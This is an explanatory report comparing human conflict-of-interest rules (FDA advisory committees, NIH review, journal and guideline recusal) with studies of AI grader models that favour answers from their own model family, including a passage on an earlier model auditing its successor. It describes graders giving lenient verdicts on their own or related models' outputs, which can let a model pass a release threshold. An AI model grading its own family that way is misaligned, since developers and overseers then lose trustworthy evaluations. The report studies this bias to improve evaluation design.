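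Two scholars at George Mason University compared the votes of FDA advisory committees with what investors had expected. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that committees with conflicted members approved 70.0% of drugs and the others 69.1%. The conflicted committees made up most of the sample but produced fewer than half of the approvals that surprised the stock market. Market surprise is a doubtful measure here, because investors who expect a committee to be lenient will not be surprised when it is. Gaffney also points out that the study compared overall approval rates, so it can't show whether the FDA agreed with its committees about particular drugs.

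Financial ties can shift individual votes without changing a committee's decision. In a later talk, reported by AJMC, Pham-Kanter said that members tied to a sponsor may be about 10 percentage points more likely to support approval. At the median meeting, about 13% of those present had a conflict. On a committee of 15, that is two people, who together would add about a fifth of a vote to the expected total for approval. This would rarely change the result, so the panel's size protects the decision even when individual members are biased. An AI company lacks this protection if it lets one grader model or one red-team leader decide.

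### Which ties keep a grant reviewer out

Funders and regulators have to write rules before these disputes are settled. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, has two levels of exclusion for people who review grant applications. Reviewers can't serve on the panel if they have a major role in an application or would profit directly if it succeeded. Reviewers with a lesser tie to an application stay on the panel, but they may not read, discuss or score that application and must leave the room when it comes up.

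The lesser ties include an indirect financial interest of more than $10,000, such as fees or shares. They also include a job or recent job interview at the applicant's institution, recent joint work, and a letter of support for the application. The interests of close family members count as the reviewer's own. NIH doesn't usually treat work in the same scientific area as a conflict, and it doesn't exclude people just for belonging to the same research network or appearing together on a paper with a huge number of authors. Without those exceptions, small fields would soon run out of reviewers.

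A grant reviewer may judge a scientific rival. The recusal rule relies on reviewers to say so if they doubt their own objectivity, but experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that people are poor at judging how biased they are.

NIH is stricter about contracts, where any conflict keeps the reviewer out of the whole meeting. The policy is based on a regulation from HHS, the federal health department, which generally bars someone with a conflict over one proposal from reviewing any other proposal that answers the same request. Otherwise, if three companies bid for one contract, a reviewer who works for the first could help it by marking down the other two. Similarly, when evaluators rank AI models against each other, a developer's employee who scores only the rival models still affects where the developer's own model finishes.

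The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has a different panel review panel members' own applications, because it assumes that people who meet regularly may not be objective about one another. Choosing another reviewer from the same panel would not solve this problem. A company safety team that has to judge a colleague's work has a similar problem.

The regulation also allows waivers, but on narrower terms than the courts' rule of necessity. The official in charge can waive a reviewer's real conflict only after finding that there is no other practical way to get the expertise and that the conflict is too small to be likely to affect the advice. An expert with a large stake can't get this waiver, even if no other expert is available.

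### Waivers at the FDA

According to the FDA, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code bars members of its advisory committees from a meeting if the matter under discussion could affect their financial interests, unless they receive a waiver. The interests of a spouse or child count too. Shares in a competitor are as relevant as shares in the company that makes the drug, because the decision could affect both.

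In January 2025 an FDA advisory committee considered an injection for leg pain caused by a damaged disc in the spine. One member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, and so might have gained if the new product failed. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the FDA granted a waiver because it decided that it needed the member's expertise and that the holdings, less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate, were too small to matter. The rule for federal judges makes no exception for small holdings. NIH's limit is a fixed sum, which is easier to check but doesn't account for the fact that $10,000 may tempt a junior researcher more than a wealthy surgeon.

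Exclusions are rare. At the 17 meetings on opioids and related drugs that GAO examined, the FDA issued 496 invitations to members and recorded 15 recusals. It granted one waiver for a financial conflict and seven permissions to members whose ties might only look like a conflict. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012.

The FDA publishes its reasons for each financial waiver but not the method it uses to decide. It used to publish a ten-step procedure for deciding whether an advisory committee member had a conflict and whether the need for the member outweighed it. It withdrew the document in 2019 and had not published a replacement as of March 2026. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether the FDA treats similar members alike.

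Ties that run through an organisation can also escape notice. Some patient and consumer representatives on committees are active in groups that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to these members than to its scientists. Similarly, an AI evaluator could pass a check of personal finances even if their employer depends on donations from a developer.

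### Disclosure in journals and how long a tie lasts

Medical journals expect a reviewer with a stake to step aside, but they let an author with one publish after declaring it. The usual standard comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors use its form to declare payments, shares, grants and similar ties over the past 36 months to any organisation whose interests the work might affect, including the maker of a rival drug as well as the sponsor.

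Declaring a payment doesn't reduce a sponsor's control over a study. In January, ICMJE (2026) updated its recommendations, revising the guidance on academic freedom and agreements with sponsors and adding a section on authors' access to data. These subjects are closer than disclosure to the problem the Cochrane review raised, since authors need to see all the data to correct a flattering account of them. Disclosure can also have side effects on those who make it and those who read it.

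All these bodies have had to decide when an old tie stops mattering, a question Chief Justice Roberts put to the majority in *Caperton*. NIH counts fees from the past year, joint research from the past three years, and teacher-student relationships from the past ten. HHS (2025) also uses a three-year period in its definition of a "professional associate". The disclosure period for American cardiology guidelines is the 12 months before work on the document began. The FDA's form covers current interests, though the agency may decide that an older one still looks bad.

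A tie to a mentor should reasonably require recusal for longer than a speaking fee does, but the spread from one year to ten suggests that the exact periods are based more on convention than on measurement. The choice between one year and three could determine whether someone who has moved from an AI company to an outside evaluator may assess their old employer's next model.

### A voice without a vote

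The American Heart Association (AHA) and the American College of Cardiology (ACC), which jointly write guidelines for treating heart disease, have a rule that falls between exclusion and disclosure. They accept that experts with ties to industry can improve these guidelines, provided that someone manages the ties (AHA/ACC, 2025). Members with a relevant tie may help write a guideline but may not vote on the sections that the tie affects. The chair and a majority of the committee must have no relevant ties.

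The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, sets out its recusal rules in its *Guideline Executive Committee Policy for Managing Potential Conflicts of Interest*. Members with a conflict of interest may join a discussion once they have told the other members about it, but they may not vote, and the panel records that they abstained.

A guideline committee can limit a member's recusal to the sections where that member's ties are relevant. *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* (Gerhard-Herman, Gornik and colleagues, 2016), which covers blocked arteries in the legs, includes a table of each member's ties and the sections on which that member did not vote. The vice-chair had ownership interests in two companies and research ties to two others, so she abstained on the six sections where those ties were relevant and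 voted on the rest. The chair had no ties and voted on everything.

ACC/AHA (2019) requires members to report all relationships, including those of people in their household, connected with making, marketing, distributing or reselling healthcare goods, so they must declare ties to competitors too. The policy is stricter for guidelines on preventing heart disease, such as those on blood pressure and cholesterol. Because these guidelines affect so many people, nobody with a relevant tie may join the writing committee. For its own clinical documents, the ACC also bars anyone employed by industry, even part-time. Under that rule, a developer's staff could not help write a verdict on its model, even if they had relevant expertise.

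Taking away someone's vote works only if the vote is how they influence the result. In *Williams*, the Supreme Court rejected the assumption that judges influence a result only through their votes. A respected cardiologist who can't vote on a drug may still change several votes by explaining why it is promising.

Among speakers at the FDA's public hearings, who cannot vote, Gentilini and colleagues found that those with financial conflicts had between 3 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. This result is far more consistent than the one for voting members. Companies may well invite patients who did well on their drugs, which could explain much of the difference. PharmaVoice reported on an analysis of 1,481 testimonies in which speakers disclosed a conflict in 43% of cases, but the study wasn't designed to measure whether the testimony influenced the agency's decisions.

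In experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents leaned towards a figure they had already seen, so the order in which people speak may matter as much as who votes. A panel could guard against this by recording each unconflicted member's verdict, then hearing from the conflicted expert, and then voting again. Any change would be visible, and the panel could ask members to explain it.

An AI company could use the same procedure with the engineer who built a model's safeguards. The engineer would explain how the safeguards work and answer questions only after the assessors had recorded a first view, and would have no part in the final score. With grader models, the company could also measure a critique's influence directly. An unrelated grader would score the same transcripts with and without a critique from a model in the same family as the one being evaluated, and the company would compare the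 two sets of scores.

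## How far grader models favour their own family

Studies of conflicted human experts are limited to a few hundred auditors, or to whatever votes a committee happened to cast. With grader models, researchers can have every grader judge every answer and collect thousands of verdicts. They can still easily mistake a fair preference for favouritism, since a grader may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better.

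### How a grader reaches a verdict

A grader model receives a prompt that contains the task, one or more answers and instructions about what to reward. In direct scoring it rates one answer at a time, perhaps from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison it reads two answers and picks the better one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can also measure how strongly it prefers one answer from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method and had each grader judge every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, because many graders favour whichever answer comes first.

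Lianmin Zheng and colleagues raised the question of self-preference in 2023, soon after researchers began using language models as graders. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues examined whether models that recognise their own writing also rate it more highly. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out that early studies tended to make one of two mistakes. Some compared the scores a grader gave its own answers with those it gave other models' answers, so a grader could look biased because its answers were better. Others compared the scores a grader gave its own answers with the scores a human gave them, so a generous grader could look biased even if it was equally generous to every model.

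Chen and colleagues give an example of the first mistake. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, compared its own answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and preferred its own 52.3% of the time. When Llama judged the same pairs, it preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. Three unrelated models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. By that standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama favoured its own. Comparing only Qwen's and Llama's verdicts would have made Qwen look biased.

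### Separating bias from quality

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) controlled for each family's general quality without any outside measure of it. The study used four families of downloadable models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A grader from each family compared all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No model graded its own answers, so the study measured same-family bias and not self-preference.

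Each family scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. A judge that picked different winners in the two orders therefore gave both families 0.5. P(j, c) is the average score that judge family j gave candidate family c. Each judge splits one point between the two families in each pair, which makes six points per prompt, and each family is in three pairs. A judge's four averages therefore always add up to 6 ÷ 3 = 2, with a mean of 0.5.

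The study treats each average as a sum of four parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j, c)

Here μ is the overall mean, a(j) is how high judge j scores candidates in general, b(c) is how well candidate family c scores in general, and γ(j, c) is the remainder for that pair. Since every judge's averages have a mean of 0.5, μ is 0.5 and a(j) is zero. The b terms sum to zero, and so do the γ terms for each judge and for each candidate family. Same-family bias appears in γ(f, f), where the judge and the candidate both belong to family f.

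The natural way to look for this bias is to ask whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the other three. In a table with judges as rows and candidates as columns, that comparison stays within one row. The judge gives its own family 0.5 + b(f) + γ(f, f). Because b and γ each sum to zero across the row, it gives the other three an average of 0.5 − [b(f) + γ(f, f)]/3. The difference is:

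row-wise score = 4/3 × [b(f) + γ(f, f)]

This score includes the family's strength, b(f), so a strong family's grader will seem biased, while a weak family's bias may not show.

The alternative is to stay within one column and ask whether a family gets more support from its own grader than from the other three graders. Its own grader again gives 0.5 + b(f) + γ(f, f), and the others give an average of 0.5 + b(f) − γ(f, f)/3. The family's strength is the same in both expressions, so it cancels:

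column-wise score = 4/3 × γ(f, f)

The two scores give very different pictures of the same data. Small discrepancies in the table come from rounding.

| Family | Support from its own grader | Average support from the other three graders | Row-wise score | Column-wise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
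| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Qwen's grader gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460. The difference, 0.160, is its row-wise score, which suggests a strong bias. Yi's grader gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, so its row-wise score of −0.004 suggests no bias. But the other graders also scored Qwen high and Yi low. After adjusting for this, each family gained 0.076 from having its own grader. Qwen's strength had raised its row-wise score by 0.084, and Yi's weakness had lowered its score by 0.080.

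Across the four families, the average lift was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Without Qwen's grader, the average fell to 3.7 points. Awuni and colleagues ran 72 variations of the analysis, changing the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the graders. The lift was positive in all of them, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

The order of the answers had a larger effect than family did. Swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random error alone can't explain a rate above one half, because if a grader picks the answer it prefers with probability p, independently each time, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.5. Gemma's grader reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, about the rate expected if it chose the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content.

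Scoring these reversals as ties keeps the order from helping either family, but it also discards any same-family bias in those pairs. Among the pairs where the order made no difference, the lift was 21.1 points. This suggests that the 6.7-point average combines many forced ties with a smaller number of much stronger preferences. The 21.1-point figure isn't a better estimate, though, because Qwen's grader supplied many more of those pairs than Gemma's did.

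### Checking the graders against people

The column-wise score adjusts for a family's average quality, but a grader might still detect real merits in particular answers that unrelated graders miss. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had three language-processing researchers label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They dropped one annotator under criteria they had set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 were usable.

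On those pairs, an answer had about 1.45 times the odds of winning when the grader came from its own family. That advantage rose very slightly, to 1.47, once the analysis took the human verdict into account, whereas it should have shrunk if the graders were simply recognising better answers. Controlling for answer length, similarity of style and each family's strength also made little difference.

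This is good evidence that quality does not explain the whole lift, although two annotators who agree on two-thirds of the pairs are a rough guide to quality. The graders were an even rougher guide. As a panel, they matched the agreed human label 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always guessing the most common label.

### Familiar text

A likely source of the bias is that graders give higher scores to text they can easily predict. The process a language model uses to write also assigns a probability to every token it reads, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text from a related model. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the grader's own family and −1.38 for other answers, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50% and 25% per token.

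When the researchers added this measure to a regression that already controlled for quality, length and style, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The odds ratio for having a related grader fell from about 1.35 to 1.12, though chance alone would still rarely produce an effect of that size.

The regression does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can shift the coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Some other factor might also make a related model's answers both easier for the grader to predict and better by its standards. The measure also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer.

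A better test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. Chen and colleagues came close by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both models' answers in a single style. Llama-3.1-8B overrated its own answers by 18.7 percentage points before the rewriting and by 7.2 points afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figure fell only from 8.4 to 5.9. Surface style seems to account for part of self-preference, though a rewrite by a stronger model may also have corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes.

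If this explanation is right, removing the author's name would not be enough to prevent the bias, because the grader responds to the text itself.

### How often the choice of graders changed the result

Awuni and colleagues compared several panels of graders with a balanced panel that had one grader from each family. A panel in which one grader shared a family with one of the candidates disagreed with the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Same-family bias can't account for all of these differences, since any two panels will disagree about some close cases. Gemma's grader alone disagreed with the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, largely because it so often chose the first answer, and Qwen's alone disagreed in 22.1%.

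Even so, a lift of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps between models on public rankings. In the top ten of one such ranking, AlpacaEval 2.0, the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points in May 2026. The two figures measure different things, but a developer whose grader had a bias this large could easily mistake it for an improvement in the model.

### Using human scores as a reference

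With trustworthy reference scores, researchers don't need a full table of graders and candidates. Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who worked at Amazon Web Services, collected 5,364 answers from nine models. Three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and then the nine models rated the same answers. The researchers fitted a regression which, in simplified form, is:

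grader's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the grader wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

The leniency term allows for graders that are generous to everyone, and β describes how strongly a grader responds to quality. The remaining terms, γ and λ, measure self-preference and same-family bias. Suppose leniency is zero, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and people scored two answers 0.5 each. The grader would give an unrelated model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

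The GPT graders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and both GPT and Claude graders favoured other models in their family. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama and Mistral graders did not favour other models in their family, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, most of all for faithfulness (whether an answer sticks to the material given). The typical effect was about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, which is small but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

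The regression treats human ratings as correct, so any real difference in quality that the human raters missed would count as bias. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but mostly because nearly every answer got a high score. On a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged only 0.28. The main results still held when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from grader models in other families.

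The β term may also include the effect of guessing, which the additive model leaves out. A grader that guessed would give every family about 0.5, so it would appear to favour its own family whenever the other graders rated that family lower. Yi's grader gave Yi 0.497 and the others gave it 0.421, so some of Yi's lift could come from the grader's difficulty telling good answers from bad ones. Gemma's lift is harder to explain this way, because its own grader gave it 0.543 and guessing would not have raised it above 0.5.

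### Whether stronger graders are less biased

Guesswork is a more serious problem for Chen and colleagues' method. They subtracted a "gold" judgement, the average verdict of three unrelated models, from a grader's verdict on its own answers. The gold judgement was a reasonable stand-in for human opinion. On 100 prompts, one model won 66% of the time by the gold judgement and 63% by human judgement, and the two agreed on 74 of the individual verdicts.

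By this measure, self-preference fell steeply as models grew. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, overrated itself by 41.7 points when compared with a much larger Llama model. The version with 14 billion parameters overrated itself by 2.1 points. For this reason, Chen and colleagues recommend larger graders.

But a tiny model that guessed would award itself half of the wins. If the gold judges gave it 8%, it would appear to overrate itself by 42 points without favouring its own answers. The recommendation is sound either way, but the smallest models may be incompetent rather than biased. In that case, a larger grader would fix the guessing but would not reduce any real self-preference.

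Other results give little reason to think that greater capability removes the bias. Among the Claude graders that Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested, the strongest had a clear self-preference and the two weaker ones had almost none. Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 4.6 points with small graders and 6.7 with large ones. Training a model to reason step by step before it answers gave mixed results. Of two such models built on Qwen2.5-32B, one overrated itself by 4.8 points and the other by 0.6, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 study of self-preference by Jinming Yang and colleagues as evidence that a grader's reliability depends on the model, the prompt and the method used to control bias.

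Three more recent commercial models show the bias too. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) tested how models respond to 500 prompts that carry an early sign of danger to a child, such as a request for help in winning a child's trust. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and a score of 1.7 or more counted as unacceptable. The researchers analysed 7,489 individual verdicts on five models, adjusting for each grader's strictness and each model's general quality.

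The graders' odds of rejecting a response were about 30% lower when the response was their own. For example, a grader that would otherwise reject 30% of a model's responses would reject about 23% if they were its own. The study describes this as a same-family effect, but the only model from each grader's family among the five was the grader itself, so the figure is an estimate of self-preference. It is also broader than Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.1, which changed only the name of the supposed author, because a comparison between graders also captures any preference for the text.

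The leniency barely changed the ranking of the models, because their failure rates differed so much. GPT-5.4 failed 58.0% of the prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7.0%. Opus's own verdicts made up 70% of the combined score behind these figures, because that weighting agreed best with human labels. Opus was still one of the better models when the researchers excluded its verdicts. Leniency would matter more under a fixed limit than in a ranking. If a developer could release a model only when it failed fewer than 25% of prompts, leniency that lowered its failure rate from 30% to 23% would allow the release.

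### Captions and successors

Models that grade image captions show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and then score one another's captions and their own, which produced about 1.3 million scores. They rescaled the table of average scores twice, first to give every grader the same mean and spread, and then to do the same for every caption writer. In the rescaled table, all 12 models rated their own captions more highly than the average grader did.

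The preference ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. These figures are hard to interpret, because when graders nearly agree about a model, the rescaling can turn a trivial difference into a large one. A single unusual grader can also distort them. LLaVA-1.5 scored Qwen's captions so low that it stretched the scale for Qwen, and removing LLaVA-1.5 raises Qwen's self-preference from 0.49 to 0.93.

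Graders also favoured related models, though less consistently. Four models built on Qwen gave one another 12 ratings, nine of which were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured both of its successors, the closest parallel in this research to Claude Mythos 5 judging Mythos 5.1.

### A null result and a reversal

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for same-family bias and found none. Llama, Qwen3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, each answered the same health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. For each grader, the researchers measured how far its score for one answer was above or below its average for all three. From this they subtracted the same figure for human raters, and then the average result for graders from other families. The second subtraction largely cancels out the human figure, so the method is close to the column-wise one.

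Sarvam graders favoured Sarvam answers by 0.028 standard deviations. Qwen graders rated Qwen answers 0.035 lower than other graders did, and Llama graders rated Llama answers 0.008 lower. Differences this large would occur by chance more often than not.

The result is a counterexample to the claim that every grader favours its family, but the conditions made a modest bias hard to detect. The 14 graders without extra training barely tracked human opinion on these questions, with an average correlation of 0.093, and agreed with one another only a little better, at 0.180. Some of the Sarvam graders had also been retrained by the researchers on human ratings, which may have weakened a preference that the original model had.

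*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) used large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to compare feedback on short stories. Smaller models from the same families wrote most of the feedback. Gemma's win rate was 3.80 points higher with its own family's grader than with the other two, and Llama's was 2.63 points higher, but Qwen's was 2.78 points lower. On average, feedback gained only about 1.2 points from a grader of the same family, and the paper gives no significance test for any of these figures.

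### Why the results differ

The reversal for Qwen is hard to explain by the estimator or the strength of the graders, because Stahl and colleagues also compared graders column-wise and used three graders that Awuni and colleagues had used. But the task and the quality of the candidates differed. Qwen was the strongest family in Awuni and colleagues' study, while in the story study the Qwen models without special training in giving feedback came last on all three collections of stories.

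Qwen's grader may respond more strongly to quality than the others do. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, it was the most consistent of the four graders when the answers changed places. A grader that responds more strongly to quality will rate a strong model from its own family higher than other graders do and a weak one lower, so its column-wise score could be positive in one study and negative in the other without any same-family bias. Part of Qwen's 0.076 may therefore reflect better grading, and a regression with a β term for each grader could show how much.

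Familiarity may also have had less effect in the story study. Stahl and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to change how half of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen versions wrote feedback. If graders favour text that resembles their own, that training could have made the feedback less similar to theirs.

The bias varies in size with the type of task, even within a single study. Most of the models that Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested showed more self-preference on open questions than on summaries. Awuni and colleagues found a lift of 7.7 points on prompts from two common benchmarks and 3.9 on WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users.

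Scoring on more factual criteria does not reliably reduce this bias. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed unusually high self-preference on logical correctness, which includes factual accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues, by contrast, got their null result on more subjective criteria such as clarity and helpfulness. Code and mathematics might be different, because running a program or checking a proof can settle whether an answer is right, but Awuni and colleagues did not test them.

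None of these studies had a grader score an AI system's conduct over a long simulated session, as Mythos 5 did when it audited its successor. The evidence gives Anthropic good reason to suspect that Mythos 5 favoured its successor in that audit, but it doesn't show how much to subtract from the scores.

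## What should count as the same model family

Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 clearly belong to the same family. Many other pairs are harder to classify because developers build on each other's published models and train on each other's outputs. A rule against same-family graders could define a family by who made the models, whether they share a base model (the network after its first long training on general text), whether one learned from the other's outputs, or how similarly they behave.

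### Three tests of origin

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is hard to assign to one family because the company DeepSeek made it by training a base model from Alibaba's Qwen series on text from DeepSeek's own model R1. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used it as a grader alongside Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 and counted three families. Counting by developer or by base model gives only two, with R1-Distill grouped with DeepSeek-V3 by developer and with Qwen2.5-72B by base model.

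| Grader | Model it scores | Same developer | Same base model | One trained on the other's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes | Probably not | Unknown |
| GPT-4o | Mistral-7B after training on GPT-4o's answers | No | No | Yes |
| A Qwen model | Claude | No | No | Disputed |

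The developer's name is the easiest of these facts to check, and it identifies who profits from a good score. But experiments on training data show that the name is a poor guide to whether two models have the same preferences.

### How a preference passes through training data

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies arrangements with three models. A generator writes answers to a set of prompts, a student learns to imitate them, and a judge scores the student. Preference leakage occurs when the judge scores the student too highly because the judge and the generator are related. The two can be related by being the same model, by one inheriting from the other (starting from its weights or training on its outputs), or by belonging to the same family, with a similar architecture and overlapping training data.

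In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training to avoid the influence of other models' text. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the answers of pairs of trained copies with the same base model on 1,305 questions from two benchmarks.

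The leakage score compares what two judges think of the same student. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of generator i, and let A(i, j) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). Then:

leakage score = ½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (W(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i)]

Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's 60% of the time, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 10 points above it, which is 20% of the average. The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20%, so the score is 20%.

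The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. If the students were evenly matched, a score of 23.6% would mean each won about 62% of the time when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did. Llama and Gemini also favoured their own students, with scores of 16.4% and 21.9%. A rule based on developers or base models would not have recused any of these judges.

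GPT-4o and Llama were the exception, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. This doesn't prove that they were fair, because the score measures only disagreement between the two judges. If both had overrated GPT-4o's student by the same amount, the score would still have been zero.

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and generator, using Mistral students and the GPT–Gemini comparison throughout.

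| Relation of judge to generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator was itself a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator was itself a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same developer but a different series, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student trained on the judge's text wrote the answers that trained a second student. The judge favoured the second student almost as much as the first. Two steps through training text preserved far more of the preference than a shared developer did, so counting steps of descent, as courts do with a court judge's relatives, would be misleading.

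The 2.8% figure may be too low. The judges in that test, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were weaker, and a judge that guesses more often shows less of any preference it has. All five figures also come from one pair of generators and one small student model.

The method of training also mattered. When the generator only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices, the score was 5.2%. When the student saw a few of the generator's answers in its prompt, without training, leakage disappeared. Mixing in other text reduced the score roughly in proportion, and there was no threshold below which it vanished. A rule about training on another model's outputs therefore has no natural cut-off. If any amount counted, the rule might exclude nearly every grader, because the web now contains so much text from language models.

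### When the ancestry is in dispute

Such a rule also depends on developers knowing, and admitting, what they trained on. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* reports the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to CyberScoop, the agencies also claimed that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies accepted distillation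 as a legitimate and useful research technique.

China rejected the accusation, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Its embassy had already called a similar claim in a White House memo "pure slander", as reported in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

Suppose a company wants an unrelated grader for Claude and chooses a Qwen model. The grader may have learned partly from Claude if the American account is right, while the two models are separate if the Chinese account is right. Even the American account doesn't establish how much of a particular model's training text came from Claude, since access to outputs doesn't show what a developer did with them.

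*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory lists the American models each company targeted. A cautious developer could treat each company's models and their listed targets as possible relatives without deciding which government to believe, and then test whether the Qwen grader rates Claude more highly than other graders do. The result is hard to predict because Li and colleagues measured how teacher models judge their students' work, not the reverse.

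### Similar mistakes as a test of kinship

A model family can be defined by behaviour, without considering origin. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which measures how much more often two models agree on multiple-choice questions than their accuracy alone would predict.

Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models assign to option o. Multiplying them and adding up over the options gives the chance that the models would pick the same answer to that question. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. For questions with k options, two independent models would agree this often:

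chance agreement = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) / (k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that always commit to one of four options and are each right 60% of the time would agree on 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 41% of questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 60%, their CAPA is 0.19/0.59, or about 0.32. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

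Goel and colleagues calculated the similarity measure for nine graders and 39 models on 8,707 hard questions. The models also answered the same questions in free text, and the graders marked those answers right or wrong without an answer key. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84 across the graders. Accuracy explains much of that correlation, because accurate models tend to resemble capable graders and also deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation for individual graders ranged from 0.35 (Llama 3.3 70B) to 0.65.

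A judge's preference for models in its own family can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

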